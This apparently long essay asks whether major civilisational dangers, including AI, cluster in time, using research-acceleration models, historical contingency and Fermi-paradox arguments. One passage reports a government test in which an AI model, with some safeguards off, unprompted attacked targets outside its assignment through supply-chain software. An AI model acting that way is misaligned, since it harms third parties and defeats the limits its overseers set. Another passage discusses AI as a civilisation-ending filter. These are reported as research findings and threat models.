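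S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows at a steady rate g, technology eventually grows at λg/β, which is 1.25 per cent a year when g is 4 per cent.

To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 per cent a year, multiplying by about 600 over ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI training runs stop getting bigger and AI research does not speed itself up, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. By their formula, this would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

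The weakest step in the argument is from thinking to technology. Researchers need laboratories and materials as well as ideas, and some experiments take years however clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could simulate many experiments, design the rest much better and learn more from old data. Some fields, such as mathematics, hardly need experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that these obstacles multiply the research effort required by ten, and in their conservative scenario AI still easily supplies that much.

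But MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable formula, which they credit to Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the model of rising and falling existential risk. It makes progress depend on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase would raise growth from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent, or about 13 times the original rate, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that the case for a century in a decade is then no longer clear. Nobody knows which formula would hold, because research effort has never increased by anything like this much.

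### Why the challenges might arrive together

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion with less mathematics. It argues that progress has always depended on human labour, and that AI could remove this limit. A single surge of invention could then produce many challenges "around the same time". It gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which led to climate change and helped make nuclear weapons possible.

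That precedent shows how one broad change in technology can lead to very different dangers, but climate change and nuclear weapons took well over a century to follow from the steam engine. The argument holds only if AI leads to such dangers much faster than steam did.

If all research sped up, the dangers that depend on it would arrive sooner and closer together. Suppose that, at the ordinary rate of progress, one danger would arrive in 2040 and another in 2060. If all research becomes ten times as fast from 2030, the ten years of progress needed for the earlier danger take one year, and the thirty years needed for the later one take three. The dangers then arrive in 2031 and 2033, two years apart instead of 20.

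The result is different if some research speeds up more than other research:

| Speed-up from 2030 | Earlier danger | Later danger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2060 | 20 years |
| Tenfold for both | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years |
| Tenfold for the earlier danger, twofold for the later | 2031 | 2045 | 14 years |
| Tenfold for the earlier danger only | 2031 | 2060 | 29 years |
| Twofold for the earlier danger, tenfold for the later | 2035 | 2033 | 2 years, in reverse order |

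AI could spread dangers out as well as bunch them together. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology advancing faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Dangers that depend mostly on software would probably arrive close together, and those that need new factories or long physical trials would come later. But they also expect AI and robots to speed up manufacturing eventually, which would bring those later dangers forward.

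The possible dangers they name include engineered diseases that spread faster and resist treatment, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, and machines that build things atom by atom, the nanotechnology that Joy feared in 2000. The nuclear danger could also grow, since a much larger industrial economy could build far more nuclear weapons than exist today.

The compression would make every danger harder to manage, even if it created no new ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the first atomic test would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. But people would not think or negotiate ten times as fast. Governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after the first scientific warning about CFCs. If technology had been advancing ten times as fast, those years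 would have brought 130 years' worth of advances at the historical rate. AI might help by speeding up the development of vaccines, clean energy and other defences, but somebody would still have to approve and deploy them.

### What AI adds so far

All of this is about AI that can do most research. The evidence on what current systems add to dangerous work is more mixed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better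 at four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. It is also better evidence of how many people could use a dangerous technique than of when the technique arrives, which depends on the most skilled people rather than beginners. The viruses that researchers designed with AI in 2025 are better evidence of that timing, although they infect only bacteria.

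In computer security the progress is clearer. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of software task AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling about every 4.2 months. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a later test in which the institute put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent.

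These percentages depend on what the models tend to try as well as what they can do, and a simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company. Although a cyberattack is not one of the four dangers, it could bring one of them forward for a particular group by letting that group steal an AI model or the research behind a pathogen and skip years of work.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

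The largest accelerations depend on AI that improves AI, which many people call *recursive self-improvement*. Two economists think this term has caused a lot of confusion because people define it so differently, according to their note published by METR (2026), which tests how capable AI systems are.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. In a feedback loop, what a system produces today helps improve it tomorrow. Most technologies have some such loop, and AI has had one for a long time. In a self-sustaining acceleration, which is much rarer, AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The paper derives the conditions for this in a series of simple models and warns against assuming that fully automating AI research would be enough by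 itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difference with the photocopier. The first successful office copier, the Xerox 914, came out in 1959 and presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one. This feedback loop faded almost at once. The feedback loop in AI research could fade in the same way if a first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, the second generation managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains kept shrinking.

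The formula for technological growth shows what decides the matter. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that better software increases their effective number in proportion. Research effort S then rises in step with the level of software A, and the growth rate becomes

α × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, every doubling of A would cut the growth rate by about two-thirds. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore possible only if software ideas become harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general. Some estimates suggest that they do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of acceleration at roughly even.

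Other researchers disagree about how strong the loop would be in practice. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two further loops, in which advances in one field help research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of work elsewhere automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Like Roodman's infinities, this result is better read as a sign that the model is unstable than as a forecast, but it does show that moderate automation outside software could matter a lot.

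Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line. It argues that AI will become central to AI research, but that developers will get more repetition and waste as they add computing power and AI agents. This is the "stepping on toes" problem that λ is meant to capture, and if the waste is bad enough, λ could be far below 0.75.

Watching how fast AI improves may not settle the argument. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, AI can improve quickly without any self-amplification, for example because companies spend more on it. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees progress speed up. If companies share their improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even though no single company is. To know whether a compressed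 decade is coming, people would therefore have to measure the feedback itself, including how much each generation of AI contributes to the next and how quickly.

### The dates that came before AI

Even a very strong feedback loop between the dangers could affect only what comes after it. People had caused most of the present warming, built thermonuclear weapons and learned to splice genes before general-purpose AI models existed. Dating AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 doesn't change this, because the programs of that time could not have helped anyone splice genes.

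AI may have moved only one of these dates, the latest one for engineered pathogens, when AI models first designed working viruses. If biologists without AI would have needed until 2045 to match this, and we date each danger from when it could cripple civilisation, then AI shortened the spread of the four from about 95 years to 75. But nearly all of those 75 years lie between the hydrogen bomb and the arrival of capable AI. AI could have done little to shorten that wait, because for most of it no AI could do the research.

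## Would the same dangers cluster if history were run again?

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it play again. He expected small early differences to produce very different animals, probably with no humans among them. If the last two centuries of technological development were rerun with different inventors, wars and luck, the dangers might again arrive within decades of each other, or one might come centuries before the rest.

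### Inventions made more than once

When several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, none of them is indispensable. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. According to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901 and found five claimants for the steamboat alone. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives two later cases. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both invented the jet engine in the 1930s, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented the integrated circuit in 1959.

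The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810, and other scientists later made them independently. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers and engineers had been pointing out such cases for a century and a half, so people had discovered multiple discovery itself many times.

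But Merton's evidence leaves plenty of room for chance. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The chance that exactly k men grab a given apple is then about

e^(−1) / k!

This predicts 184 apples with two hands on them and 61 with three, close to Merton's counts. It also predicts 368 apples with no hand on them, so there is a 37 per cent chance that everyone will miss a discovery that is ready to be made in any one round of picking. But a missed apple stays on the tree, so on this model chance rarely delays a discovery for long. If each round lasts five years, the chance that everyone misses it for 15 years is only about 5 per cent.

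The model is too simple, because it predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers, and Merton recorded at least eight. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), which analysed more than 40 million journal articles, also found more large multiples than the model predicts, though it supports Merton's view that discoveries depend more on their historical setting than on individual genius. It counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. This test is loose because two papers can displace an older one for different reasons.

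A bigger limitation is that these inventors worked in similar circumstances. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours in 1876, but both men knew the same telegraph technology and hoped to sell to the same companies. Replacing Bell with Gray is therefore a much smaller change to history than removing a world war.

Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test. People in the Near East, China and Mexico took up farming independently, and writing followed in each place roughly five to seven thousand years later. But the Incas ran an empire of about ten million people without writing, and nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived. The intervals between farming and writing differed by about two thousand years, far longer than the 75-year cluster, but economies then grew by only 0.05 per cent a year. At that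 rate, two thousand years brought about as much growth as 33 years at today's 3 per cent. If the same amount of luck applied to modern technologies, it would move their dates by decades.

### Inevitable, but when?

Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* holds that unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This could be false, because some technologies might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried. If it is true, every history in which development continues long enough will include hydrogen bombs, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. But the conjecture sets no limit on how long this takes, so a history in which nuclear weapons arrive in 1945 and advanced AI in 2945 fits it as well as ours does.

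In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably ever since people learned to control fire. He argues that the method is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He thinks that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.

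The transistor was invented in 1947, about 75 years before general-purpose AI. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023) cites some evidence that humans first controlled fire as early as 1.5 million years ago. If AI became inevitable then, it was still far off for almost all of the time since. Amodei's claim is therefore compatible with almost any date for AI.

The claim also supports his view that nobody can stop AI or slow it much, a view that suits his commercial interests because he sells AI. Elsewhere in the essay he warns that "clean-sounding stories" about AI can easily be wrong. He is criticising people who think AI will inevitably seek power, but the warning applies equally to the claim that AI follows inevitably from the transistor. His later call for an industry agreement on the pace of progress makes sense only if people can still change when AI arrives.

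### Fission and the war

The atomic bomb is the best example of an accident of timing. Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of fission in December 1938, nine months before war began in Europe.

Physicists could easily have found fission in 1934, four years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some of its nuclei, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. In some experiments they covered the uranium with foil to block its natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. By 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was also close, so if Hahn and Strassmann had failed, somebody else would probably have succeeded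 within a year or two.

The war mattered more than the date of the discovery, because it determined how much governments would spend. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly a fifth of what the US government spent in 1940 but only about 2 per cent of what it spent in 1945. A peacetime Congress would probably not have put so much into a weapon that might not work.

France gives some idea of how long it takes to develop a bomb in peacetime. It set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945 and tested a bomb in February 1960, a little over 14 years later. If the first bomb had taken that long after the discovery of fission, it would have arrived in 1953. But the French knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Without that knowledge, governments might have spent another decade or so on reactors for ships and power stations, which would put the first bomb in the mid-1960s.

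The hydrogen bomb would have come later still. The wait between a country's first atomic bomb and its first hydrogen bomb ranged from under three years in China to more than eight in France. Without the war, the hydrogen bomb might have been delayed from 1952 to as late as 1975. If Fermi had recognised fission in 1934 and the later steps had taken as long as they actually did, it would have come in 1948.

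### Chips for playing games

AI had a different kind of luck. Three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest. It had an error rate of 15.3 per cent with five guesses per picture, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual way to train them, by 1963 and then reinvented it twice. Japanese researchers had described deep networks for images by 1982. But the ordinary processors of the time ran neural networks poorly, because the networks need enormous numbers of multiplications at once and the processors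 fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel.

Graphics chips do many simple calculations in parallel, because drawing a moving scene requires it. Engineers had tried to build chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but custom silicon was expensive and had too few buyers. Gamers provided a mass market for graphics chips. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, with a project a year later that did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

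We can roughly estimate how much later AI would have arrived without these chips. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a graphics chip trained neural networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Intel engineers replied the next year that well-written programs narrowed the gap to about 2.5 times on average, though they tested general computing tasks and their company sold ordinary processors. If ordinary processors doubled in power every two years, they would have taken between 3 and 12 years to catch up. Hooker's comparison of 16,000 cores with four chips suggests a gap of 4,000 times, or 24 years. That is probably far too long, because each graphics chip contains hundreds of small processors and the later team also used better software.

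The use of graphics chips for neural networks was a multiple discovery, since Hooker cites groups who tried it from 2004 onwards. Once the chips existed, somebody was likely to use them this way. Researchers can also influence which chips companies make, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out, so without video games they might eventually have persuaded a company to build suitable ones.

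The lottery could also have delayed AI. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that hardware can speed up research by concentrating effort on what already runs well, but can also hold back ideas that don't suit it. Perhaps a neglected approach would have produced capable machines sooner, but Hooker says it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Her longest delay began in 1837, when Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. As Merton would expect, other people rediscovered his main ideas, but it took about a hundred years. A delay that long in just one of the dangerous technologies could have changed the cluster a lot.

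### How far the dates could have moved

The ranges below are rough, deliberately wide judgements of when each danger could first cripple civilisation. For climate change, they rely on the earlier calculation that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years.

| Danger | Actual date | Early date, and what might have caused it | Late date, and what might have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
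| Climate change | c. 1950 | 1930: a world economy twice as large | 1970: a world economy half as large |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1948: Fermi recognises fission in 1934 | 1975: no world war |
| Engineered pathogens | 2020s | 2000: a secret state programme succeeds | 2050: biologists get no help from AI |
| Advanced AI | 2020s | 2010: a mass market for neural-network chips in the 1990s | 2050: no graphics chips |

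The actual dates span about 75 years. Within these ranges, they could have spanned as little as 40 years (1970 to 2010) or as much as 120 (1930 to 2050). If each date were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the average span would be about 87 years. The chance that four random dates in a 250-year industrial era would fall within 40 years of each other is 1.4 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for 75 years and 28 per cent for 120. So luck could have made the cluster look either much more striking or fairly ordinary.

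It could also have changed part of the order. Climate change and the hydrogen bomb could have swapped places, and so could pathogens and AI, but in all these histories the older two dangers come before the newer two.

An accident would have to delay one danger by much more than this to break up the cluster. Four random dates in a 250-year era have an even chance of falling within about 154 years of each other. The actual dates would span that long only if AI or engineered pathogens had not arrived until shortly after 2100. Neither the war nor the graphics chip accounts for a change that large. A century-long ban might, and so might a catastrophe that ended research before the later dangers arrived.

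Accidents that shifted all the dangers together would leave the cluster intact. If industry had taken off in medieval China or not until the year 2500, all four dates would have moved by centuries, but the gaps between them might have been much the same. Smaller accidents can also move dates together. Without the Second World War, both computers and atomic bombs would probably have come later, since weapons designers and military agencies paid for much early computing. Treating the four dates as independent therefore probably exaggerates how much the gaps would vary.

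### The same story on other worlds

Civilisations on other planets would be the ideal reruns of history. In the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, an astronomer says that if she met aliens she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei, who took his essay's title from that scene, imagines thousands of worlds where a species learns to use tools, faces the crises of industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and then meets its hardest test when it builds thinking machines.

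The comparison with adolescence assumes that civilisations go through a common stage, which is what it needs to prove. We know that teenagers are going through a stage because we have watched many people grow up, but nobody has watched another civilisation do so, and Amodei's sequence is only the order in which things happened in ours.

Physics gives some reason to expect parts of the cluster on other planets. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* estimates that fires in the open need an atmosphere with at least about 18 per cent oxygen. Without fire, a species could hardly smelt metal, and without metal it would have trouble building a radio, so any civilisation with radios probably burned fuel first. But the supply of fuel depends on geology, and a planet without much coal or oil might industrialise slowly or not at all. The share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most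 easily, depends on the planet's age. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium on Earth, but would make up only about 0.3 per cent on a similar planet a billion years older, where bomb fuel would be harder to produce.

### Civilisations that heat their planets

Climate change is the only one of the four dangers that researchers have modelled in detail for other worlds. The astrophysicist Adam Frank thinks civilisations like ours probably always cause it, Scientific American reports. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) presents simple equations for a population that changes its planet by using up resources. In some runs the population settled at a sustainable level, in others it boomed and then partly died off, and in others it collapsed.

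Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, added a climate model and assumed that civilisations get all their energy from burning fuel. While the population is still far below what the planet can support, it grows at the rate

R₀ × [1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP − ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²]

P is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and T is the temperature, and P₀ and T₀ are their starting values. R₀ is the growth rate before technology. ΔP is the rise in carbon dioxide that goes with enough technology to double that rate, and ΔT is the warming the civilisation can tolerate, set at 5°C. Burning fuel helps the population at first, but the harm grows with the square of the temperature rise and eventually outweighs the benefit.

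In the model, the outcome depends mostly on a number called γ. This is the warming a full-sized population would cause in one natural growth period (1/R₀), divided by the warming it can tolerate. If γ is well above 1, climate change stops the population's growth long before it reaches the limit the planet could otherwise support. The best fit for Earth since 1820 is 1.94. On a planet that starts with very little carbon dioxide, γ reaches 181 and the population peaks at about a thousandth of that limit. On one that starts with about twenty times as much carbon dioxide as pre-industrial Earth, γ is 0.25 and the population reaches 89 per cent of the limit, because extra carbon dioxide has less effect when the air already holds a lot.

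When Savitch and colleagues varied the orbits and starting temperatures of their simulated planets, only those on the outermost orbits escaped climate trouble. This is decent evidence that such trouble doesn't depend on the peculiarities of human history. But much of the result follows from their assumptions, since the simulated civilisations have no energy source other than combustion and never respond to the warming.

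The model's runs also give a rough idea of timing. In one, on a planet slightly further from its star than Earth is from the Sun, the population peaked about two centuries after it began to rise steeply. If that is typical, the other dangers would have to arrive within a couple of centuries of industrial take-off to coincide with climate change. The model can't show whether they would, because it doesn't include nuclear weapons, pathogens or AI.

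### AI as a filter

Robin Hanson coined the term *Great Filter* for whatever prevents lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread across the stars. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI could be that filter. He uses a version of the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we could detect by multiplying the rate at which stars form by a string of fractions and by L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. With optimistic values for the rest, the number of civilisations in our galaxy is

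N ≈ 0.01 × L

Garrett argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will probably meet disaster before it can settle other planets. He therefore estimates that L, the lifetime of a technological civilisation, is 100 to 200 years. That would mean only one or two civilisations exist in the galaxy at a time, which is consistent with astronomers not having found any.

Garrett assumes that AI appears early in the development of every technical civilisation. That may be right, but because he assumes it, his paper can't be evidence that other histories would follow our sequence. The lack of detected signals from other civilisations also supports his argument less than it seems to. He acknowledges that biologists often prefer far lower values for the chance that life and intelligence arise. If that chance is one in a billion instead of one in ten, the formula gives fewer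 than one civilisation per galaxy, even if each lasts a billion years.

AI may also be a poor filter, because a machine that had destroyed its makers could itself spread through the galaxy. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that we should expect a civilisation that gets past AI to send out at least quiet probes, since goals such as preserving knowledge would make that rational. There may also be no single filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that the ordinary odds of surviving in a dangerous universe may be enough to explain why we see no other civilisations. If a species faces ten separate dangers and has an even chance of surviving each, it has only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving them all.

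A year after explaining the silence by civilisations that die young, Garrett (2025) proposed in *Blink and you'll miss it* that civilisations may last a very long time but quickly move on to technologies we can't detect. He calculates how long a civilisation would be detectable using the growth model's formula for the gap between two dangers, replacing the two thresholds with the lowest and highest levels of technology we can detect. If the upper level is a million times the lower one, the window lasts about 2,000 years when technology doubles every century, 100 years when it doubles every five years, and 20 years when it doubles every year.

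### Why the silence tells us little

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, think the apparent absence of alien civilisations may not need explaining. People who use the Drake equation usually put in a single best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. In a made-up example, nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each is set to the midpoint, 0.1, a star has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, about 21 per cent of simulated galaxies have none, because a few low values are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

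They then did this with their own estimates of the real uncertainties. The largest by far was how often life begins, which they took to be uncertain by many powers of ten. Before considering the silence, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Considering it raised the chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on what counts as silence. Finding no radio signals from nearby stars raises the figure very little, whereas finding no settlers in our part of the galaxy raises it a lot.

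Our failure to detect alien civilisations mostly lowers the estimate of how often life begins. The median estimate of the share of suitable planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime fell by at most about half. The lack of detections is therefore very weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. This result depends on our being much less certain about how often life begins than about how long civilisations survive. It would change if biologists narrowed their uncertainty about the origin of life to less than about seven powers of ten, which seems unlikely to happen soon.

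To explain an empty sky, self-destruction would also need to have almost no exceptions. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even 99 per cent of civilisations destroying themselves would do little to resolve the puzzle, since the other 1 per cent could still be numerous and easy to see. Even proof that nearly all civilisations perish would not show that their dangers arrived together, because a civilisation can die from one danger, or from several that come a thousand years apart.

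### One history

We have only one case. Suppose you started out thinking that every possible share of civilisations with clustered dangers, from none to all, was equally likely. After seeing one history with a cluster, you should be 95 per cent confident that the share is between 16 and 99 per cent. Seeing a second would raise the lower end only to 29 per cent.

Even the first of these ranges may be too narrow, because people may ask why the dangers cluster only in histories where they do. If so, seeing a cluster gives no evidence of how common clusters are, and the range again runs from none of the histories to all of them.
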